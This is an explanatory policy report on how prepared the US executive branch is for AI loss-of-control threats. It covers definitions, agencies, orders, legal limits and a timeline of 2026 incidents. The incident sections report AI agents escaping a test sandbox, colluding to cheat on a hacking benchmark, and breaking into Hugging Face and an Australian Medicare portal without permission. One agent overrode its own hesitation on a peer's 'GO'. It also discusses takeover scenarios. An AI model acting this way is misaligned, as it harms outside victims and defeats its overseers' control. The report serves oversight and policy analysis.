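# How prepared the US executive branch is for AI national security threats, and what legal powers it has to respond

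## What is a loss-of-control threat, and which parts of the US government would face it?

The US executive branch consists of the president and the departments and agencies under him. It runs the armed forces and the intelligence services, and it enforces the laws that Congress passes. In recent years it has also had to deal with national security problems from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. Companies increasingly set up their models as AI agents, which take actions by themselves over many steps, such as running code or using websites.

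### Misuse, theft and loss of control

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency. One is misuse, where the model does what people ask and the danger comes from those people. In the paper's scenario, a company adds safeguards against questions about biological weapons to a powerful model and then publishes its weights, and users find a way around the safeguards.

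Theft of model weights is a different problem, in which a foreign state, probably with help from an insider, copies a model that its American developer had judged too dangerous to develop further. Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention, because the government has few options once copies exist abroad. President Trump addressed this threat in June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their models. The partnerships also cover "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

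Loss of control can happen without anyone stealing a model or using it maliciously. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a company hands much of its AI research to its own newest model. Tests suggest that the model can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find flaws in the software that contains it. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the executives refuse because a less careful competitor might get ahead. The model eventually sets up a smaller AI in a data center outside the company's supervision, and the scenario ends with an attempted takeover. Most of this happens during internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company and outsiders wouldn't see it. Wasil and colleagues concede that these particular events are quite unlikely, but they argue that the government should prepare for loss of control as it does for pandemics and terrorist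 attacks, without knowing what form it will take.

The three threats can overlap. A state that steals a model and runs it without safeguards may also lose control of it. In the takeover story, the AI releases a pathogen and disguises the outbreak as terrorism or a natural epidemic, so officials would at first mistake it for one of these. The mistake matters because arrests and threats of retaliation work on human attackers but don't stop a program that is still running on a server.

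### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, uses the term for situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Other definitions are much wider or much narrower. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which includes many ordinary software faults. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the much narrower definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, under which control is lost only when regaining it is "either extremely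 costly or impossible".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) classified loss-of-control scenarios in a playbook for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. They found 40 scenarios in 130 works and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then ranked these by severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds), which produced a scale with three degrees.

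- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A coding agent deleted a company's database although its user had told it to change nothing. In another case OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems and resists removal, while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. An AI that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing would also belong here.
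- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects everyone. The example is human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the middle category and four into the last. Because none was a Deviation, Stix and colleagues do not count Deviations as loss of control. They set the threshold for loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. That is $1 billion adjusted for inflation, the level at which a 2011 federal risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

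The categories are more useful than the dollar threshold. The same 2011 assessment set the bar at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the threshold would have been much lower if Stix and colleagues had used one of those rows instead. They also used a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their two axes reflect the same measurement. A dollar threshold is also hard to act on, because the damage becomes known only afterwards. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment, as several did in 2026, counts as a Deviation if someone catches it at little cost, whatever it might have gone on to do. Stix and colleagues allow for this by calling some Deviations possible "canaries in the coal mine".

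In the sections that follow, loss of control means a situation in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The definition does not depend on how much damage the system does. The system that locks out its administrators therefore counts as a loss of control immediately, even before anyone has assessed the damage, while the unwanted purchase counts only as a mistake.

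The government's own terms fit loss-of-control threats only loosely. NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Its definition of "AI incident response" centers on degraded performance and on lost or leaked data, which fits a model that breaks down or that an enemy attacks better than one that performs very well at something nobody wanted.

### What a government would have to do

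Before the government can respond to a loss-of-control threat, someone has to notice it. Somani and colleagues point out that detection now relies mainly on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. A worried employee might also alert the government, but Wasil and colleagues imagine alarmed staff who don't know whom to call.

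Officials then have to judge whether the cause is a bug, a human intruder, or an AI system that nobody is controlling, and how bad the incident could get. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in the companies' published safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. If officials wait until they are certain, a system that is gaining access to more computers may become harder to stop with each hour. But a false alarm also does harm if they respond by shutting down a service that millions of people use.

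The third task is to get someone to act. Private companies own the models and most of the data centers, so the government will usually have to ask or order a developer or cloud provider to cut the power or revoke access.

The next step is containment, which means cutting an AI system off from what it needs to keep running. Gruetzemacher counts data centers, networks, electricity, factories and robots among these needs. He distinguishes accidents from systems that work against their overseers. For an accident in which automated systems interact too fast for human supervision, a circuit-breaker may be enough, like the automatic halts that stop trading on a stock exchange. A system that works against its overseers calls for measures that escalate step by step, because it may adapt to each one. Even a contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines, and if officials restore the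 network before finding them, they will have to contain the system again.

In NSPM-11, Trump told the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The purpose is to keep a supplier from shutting off a system in wartime. But if such a system went wrong, its developer could not lawfully switch it off alone under a contract of that kind, and the Pentagon would have to take part in the decision.

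Recovery comes last and may be slow, because the country would have to repair damage from both the AI and the response to it. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down power supplies, which people's life-support equipment depends on.

### The offices that would be involved

No single agency covers all these tasks. The following ones matter most.

| Body | What it is | What it could contribute |
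|---|---|---|
| White House and National Security Council | The president, his staff, and the council of senior officials that advises him on security | Makes the largest decisions and settles which agency acts |
| National Cyber Director | The president's adviser on cybersecurity policy | Coordinates cyber policy across agencies |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Head of the US intelligence agencies | Collects and combines intelligence, above all about foreign AI |
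| Department of War (the Pentagon) | The military department, formerly known as the Department of Defense | Commands military cyber forces and buys AI from developers |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | The Pentagon's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency | Has deep technical skill and identifies models with dangerous cyber capabilities |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Part of the Department of Homeland Security | Warns and helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure |
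| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | The main federal investigator of crime and foreign spying | Investigates computer intrusions and can seize equipment with a warrant |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A Commerce Department office, formerly the US AI Safety Institute | Tests AI models and knows how they behave |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | The Commerce Department office that runs export controls | Can require a license before technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons |
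| Treasury | The finance ministry | Runs economic sanctions and works with banks on their security |

In a serious crisis the question would probably go to the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where the heads of the main departments meet. RAND has built a series of exercises around such a meeting, in which players must recommend a response to an acute AI crisis. Below that level, responsibility depends partly on whose computers are affected. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, a "National Manager" identifies emerging threats to national security systems, the networks that carry military and intelligence work. NSPM-11 shows that the NSA director holds this post. A private developer's servers are generally not national security systems.

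Since October 2026 there has also been an AI task force, led by the DNI, Jay Clayton, that reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal …*). Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group is concentrating on how to use current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. The limits of current law therefore matter in practice to the administration.

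### Statutes, regulations, orders and promises

A statute is a law that Congress has passed, normally with the president's signature. If it is constitutional, it outranks everything else in this list. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes using power given to it by a statute. For example, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and BIS writes and applies the detailed export control rules under it. A court can strike down a regulation that goes further than the statute allows.

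An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a presidential memorandum such as NSPM-11 works in much the same way. The president can use either one to tell an agency how to use its existing powers, but not to give it new ones. The classic case is from 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him this power, and the owners got their mills back. NSPM-11 includes the usual clause that officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

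The name of the technology is a smaller example. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order on what federal agencies should call AI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes. The definition of AI in federal law is unchanged because only Congress can change it, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose wording for a new one. The sections below still use "AI" because the statutes do, and because the new name was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use it for the narrower category of AI that far surpasses human abilities.

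A company can usually abandon a voluntary agreement without legal penalty unless the agreement is also a contract. The administration relies heavily on such agreements. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government early access to their models but are not required to. On the day of the naming order, the White House also presented an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Supporters of this approach can point out that a company can agree to something in an afternoon, while a statute may take years. Its weakness is that the government needs the company's consent when the company may have the most to lose by giving it.

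An official who learns of a dangerous model can ask its developer to shut it down, and the developer may well agree. If it refuses, the official must cite a law that authorizes a shutdown order. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress has given them, apart from the president's own constitutional powers, which courts read narrowly when he uses them against private property in the United States. A company that receives an order without a statute behind it can ask a judge to block the order.

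The government's largest means of pressing a company without a legal command is its own spending. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with AI suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. That threat puts little pressure on a company that does not want Pentagon business. It also takes months to work, while officials may have only hours to respond to an AI system that is copying itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, found that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had left open questions about who may lawfully do what.

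## What happened in 2026 when AI agents broke out of their test environments?

AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments several times in 2026 and entered computers belonging to other companies and governments. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, but Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Governments usually heard about these events late, and in the most serious case the victim alerted the authorities before the developer knew what had happened.

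### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from the internet, and left off some of the safeguards it applies for customers to see what the models could do without them. Agents got out of the sandbox and searched online for the answers. They guessed that Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, might store them, and broke into its servers between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling.

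No human told the agents to attack anyone. They were cheating on a test, and the cheating didn't improve their scores. OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately, but they found a way to discuss the exercises with one another. Of the exercises they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, some of which may have had no solution. Some agents refused to join in. One hesitated because it had no permission to access an outside company's systems, then went ahead when another agent sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

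The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). People who spoke to Bloomberg said the attack took the models hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

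OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should have done neither, but the leaders who handled the later security incidents did not understand what the messages meant. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. After another alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

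Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity, and on July 20 the two companies compared their evidence and found that it matched. OpenAI already had software that monitors what models write while they reason, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of this software would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

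Whether this was a loss of control depends on how one reads "cannot reliably correct or stop it". The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions. Once OpenAI understood the situation, it stopped the test runs, and the agents did not prevent this. But its repair of July 5 and 6 held for only about two days, and until July 19 it could not correct behavior it had misunderstood. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that loss of control is now possible.

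Shutting everything down also took ten days from the alert of July 19. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym tests on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all remaining training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. OpenAI was willing to act and knew its own systems, so a government that ordered a shutdown would probably have to wait at least as long to be confident that no copy was still running.

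### What Washington knew in July

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, summarizes the news agency's investigation, whose sources said the FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. OpenAI replied that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them. OpenAI's own timeline, published a month later, supports the story's main point, since it dates the connection with Hugging Face to July 20.

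The FBI therefore heard about the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's models had carried it out. Hugging Face could not have told the FBI who was responsible because, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it didn't know. OpenAI had known since July 5 that its agents had broken into some of the company's own software. If a federal office had received reports of both incidents, it might have connected them sooner than the companies did. It might also have missed the connection, since OpenAI's own responders had the earlier evidence and restarted the tests.

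On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Two days later the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). It is not publicly known when OpenAI first contacted a federal agency, or whether any agency asked it to stop the research model. OpenAI says it carried out the shutdown itself, working with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike.

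Congress also had to ask for information. On July 31, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also raised the problem that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with open models that it ran itself.

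The incident prompted a bill in Congress, but President Trump did not change course. In September he defended his hands-off approach to AI rules, citing competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The incident partly supports his position. Hugging Face caught and contained the intruders without federal help, and OpenAI disclosed its connection to the incident a day after discovering it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though that does not settle who could be criminally liable when an agent breaks in by itself. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, whereas an Australian government agency did not notice when another OpenAI agent hacked it earlier, in June.

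### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and publishes statistics about it on a web portal. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

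OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, up to 54 days after the break-in, following a retrospective review of what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Another 29 days passed before its security team emailed the victim, Services Australia, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. The team used an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency's security staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, began validating the report after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email.

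OpenAI caused most of the delay, but other countries can learn from the government's part in it. In its email, OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. An employee who opens an email like that will naturally check whether the flaw is real and fix it. Unusually, though, an American company's AI agent had found and used the flaw without any human telling it to, and an ordinary process for handling software flaws has no step for reporting that to a prime minister or an AI institute.

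The Australian government had revealed the break-in by September 24, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Officials had worried that OpenAI would announce it first. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the case in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Altman about the slow disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems were potentially affected. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). Australia then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies, and the case strengthened the government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

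The known damage was small, and the incident would be a Deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. The delay in discovering it is more worrying. An agent spent part of a night inside a government system, and neither its developer nor the victim knew for up to eight weeks. It is not publicly known whether US officials learned of the case before Australia announced it.

### Federal websites and the 19 cases

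On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents visited two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and accessed data from the Census Bureau. All the information was public, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had entered SEC accounts or changed anything, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

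On the same day, the AI research lab Transluce reported a more serious incident, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI attempted a simple hack of a website belonging to the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said its reviews had found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Transluce found its evidence on the open web and passed some of it to OpenAI.

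Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). It isn't known whether the Department of Education had noticed the attempted hack before Transluce wrote about it. Even an alert security team would have trouble spotting the milder cases, because an agent reading a public page looks much like any other visitor. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research of that kind. Unlike the SEC visits, the attempted hack would have given an agency reason to investigate.

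By then OpenAI had introduced a procedure for tracking and disclosing what it calls misalignment, meaning model behavior that the developers did not want, and had published six case reports. The total reached 19 by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and most of the cases dated from May or June. The reports are useful to officials, who might otherwise have learned nothing about the events, but they arrived months late and OpenAI chose what to include. Altman said in September that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe event the company had seen, but outsiders have no complete list of incidents to check that against.

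### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice slowed its own work in response to these problems. In August it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also tightening its sandboxes and network access at the time. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, OpenAI's security staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would probably have led them to stop the tests on June 27, if the alert had counted as severe.

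The new precautions did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. It has also built a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is much faster than in July, when OpenAI first had to work out which jobs to stop. But someone must still give the order, and in July OpenAI did not realize it needed to do so until more than a week after agents had regained internet access.

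The public does not know when OpenAI told the government about the September escape or what the model did with its access. Supporters of voluntary arrangements can fairly say that OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for eleven days at its own expense. But if officials had wanted a longer pause, or the same pause at a competitor, they would have needed the agreement of the company involved or the legal power to require it.

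### The November outages

In November 2026, the damage was obvious but nobody knew the cause. According to *Six Days in November* (Grech, 2026), flights stopped across the United States on November 13, which had happened only twice before, on September 11, 2001 and in January 2023. Within six days, systems also failed at Microsoft, Apple and the biggest banks, and on the NSA's classified network. After a summer of rogue agents, many people suspected AI or foreign hackers.

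The government first tried to find out whether anyone had attacked these systems. On November 17 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters he could say with "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack". Williams (2026), in *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages*, writes that by the next day the FBI had reported finding no evidence of malicious cyber activity. Grech adds that the Director of National Intelligence found no indication of a coordinated attack. Officials had therefore ruled out an attack about five days after the flights stopped. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also concluded that the outages were probably not connected, although the weaknesses they exposed might be.

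The cause of the outages is less certain. Mullin blamed organizations for putting new technology on top of very old computer systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a more specific explanation from the *Washington Sun*. Sources at the NSA and on Wall Street told Congress that AI models had been finding security flaws so quickly that organizations rushed to install many fixes at once, and their systems could not cope. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also connects the failures with the faster discovery of flaws. On this account, the outages were separate accidents that shared a contributing cause, the rush to fix flaws that AI had helped find. No AI system attacked anything or escaped. Lawmakers were still asking for a fuller explanation when the FBI announced its finding.

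The caution about blaming AI was sensible, and the answer came fairly quickly. If officials had wrongly concluded that a rogue AI was spreading through software updates, they might have told companies to stop installing them, which would have left the flaws open to real attackers.

But the FBI was looking for malicious activity, and a loss of control can happen without it. An agent that breaks in from outside leaves traces much like a human intruder's, so investigators would probably have found one. An agent that already has permission to install updates and installs a harmful one would leave only a record of authorized work, which a search for intruders could miss. There is no evidence that this happened in November. To rule it out, investigators would need to know which AI agents were working on the affected systems and what they did there. Investigators might also have to work without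 some of their own tools, because one of the failed networks belonged to the NSA, whose technical skill they would want.

### How long each step took

The table leaves out the November outages, which the public noticed immediately. Days run from the start of each break-in.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | July 20 (day 9); earlier warning signs from late May | By July 16 (day 5), from Hugging Face; date of OpenAI's first notice to the US government not known | July 16 (day 5), with the attacker unknown; July 21 (day 10), with OpenAI named |
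| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 (day 54) | Email sent September 10 (day 83) and read September 11; prime minister's office about September 19 (day 92); US government not known | By September 24 (day 97) |
| SEC and Census websites | Not known | By September 25; exact date not known | Not known | September 25 |
| Attempted hack of Education Department website | Not known | Not known | By September 25; exact date not known | September 25, from Transluce |
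| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Not known for most cases | Not known for most cases | By October 16 |
| Research model with limited internet access | By September 20; exact date not known | By September 20 | Not known | By November; exact date not known |

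## Which offices, orders and programs has the executive branch set up?

The executive branch began to organize in earnest against AI threats on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Since then, presidents and cabinet secretaries have created most of the relevant offices and programs without a new statute. This allowed them to start quickly, but it also meant the next administration could cancel or reshape the work.

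### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

Biden's order gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. He also invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. CISA had to test AI tools that look for flaws in software. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reports that Lisa Einstein, a CISA adviser, led this trial and then became the agency's first chief AI officer. She had also helped run the first exercise in which the government and companies talked through an imaginary AI incident.

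Within days of the order, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and does not regulate companies. The institute could test a model only if the developer agreed. Congress gave it at most $10 million for fiscal 2024, when CISA had nearly $3 billion.

### The 2024 memorandum

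Executive Order 14110 also called for a separate directive on national security, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers on safety testing and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The institute had to check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also had to check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models, the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

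The institute was supposed to report to the president at least once a year on what the tests had found and whether any fixes had worked. If an agency concluded that people could use a model to significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend changes. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department had 120 days to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. All agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing.

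A developer worried about a model would therefore have known which office to call. But Biden's testing program was voluntary, like the framework Trump introduced later, and NSM-25 gave no official the power to stop a model that did badly on its tests. The program also started late in Biden's term. By the end of 2024, the institute had published results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, but every deadline for the new tests and reports fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025.

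### What Trump cancelled and what he kept

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. Later that month he signed another order, which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not need Congress's approval because Commerce had created the institute itself. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept the office as industry's main contact for testing, and told it to examine foreign models too and to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. His examples did not include autonomous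 behavior, which NSM-25 had listed. CAISI could still test for it, but Commerce no longer made it an explicit priority.

The 2024 memorandum NSM-25 stayed in force more than sixteen months longer than the order that had called for it. A presidential memorandum normally remains in force until a president withdraws it. Trump withdrew NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance.

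Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, mostly covers the AI that the military and the intelligence agencies use themselves. By October 3, the NSA and the DNI had to submit standard methods for testing such systems, and a wider group of officials had to write a joint strategy for managing those systems' risks. Companies can volunteer for joint exercises with the government in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. But NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of the yearly report to the president on the dangers of commercial models. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Department, and it does not mention CAISI.

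Its one new idea that could help in an emergency is an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of experts from outside government whom agencies could call on. The government's personnel office had 120 days to start setting it up. In a loss-of-control incident, the people who best understand the model will probably work for its developer or a competitor. A reserve would let officials recruit and vet some of them beforehand.

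In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said it dropped NSM-25 because the memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. The first complaint has some basis in the text, since Biden wanted the safety tests to cover discrimination and bias where appropriate. There is less support for the second, since NSM-25 directed officials to buy AI in a way that gave the government a wide range of systems and kept the market competitive.

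Outside readers disagreed about what the change meant. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift away from putting cautious governance first. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare instead saw NSPM-11 and the executive order of the same week as signs of a more cautious approach than Trump's initial one. Both readings can be right, because Trump wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster but had also begun to worry about what private companies' models could do to American computers.

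### The AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's steering committee

Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025, between these two memorandums. Its three parts covered faster innovation, building data centers and other infrastructure, and diplomacy. The plan only made recommendations, so each item needed an agency to carry it out and sometimes Congress to fund it. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the committee's research subcommittee examined the plan in January 2026 to prepare for possible legislation.

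The plan also addressed security threats by calling for guidance on responding to AI incidents and a center where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI systems. Banks and power companies already have centers like this. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that the project was still in an "ongoing policy dialogue" in February 2026, more than six months after the plan came out. Nick Andersen, then the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, did not know when the center would be ready.

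In Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on military policy, Congress required the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must work out how the military should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Trump signed NSPM-11 two months after the committee was due to be formed, and gave the committee no role in the work he ordered in that memorandum.

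The committee has a firmer legal basis than CAISI because neither a president nor a defense secretary can abolish it without Congress. But its scope is narrower. It advises the Pentagon on its own use of AI, and a model that escapes from a California company would not clearly fall within that scope.

### Executive Order 14409 and the clearinghouse

In spring 2026 the administration became much more worried about hacking. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined high-level meetings with Anthropic. The National Cyber Director's office reportedly drafted much of the order that followed, and Wiles reportedly pushed for its voluntary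 approach.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 2 gives agencies six tasks for protecting computer systems, and section 3 deals with early government access to models.

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
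| Prioritize the defense of the Pentagon's systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
| Issue binding directives to protect civilian federal systems; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury Secretary, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | July 2 |
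| Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | White House budget office | July 2 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Government personnel office | August 1 |

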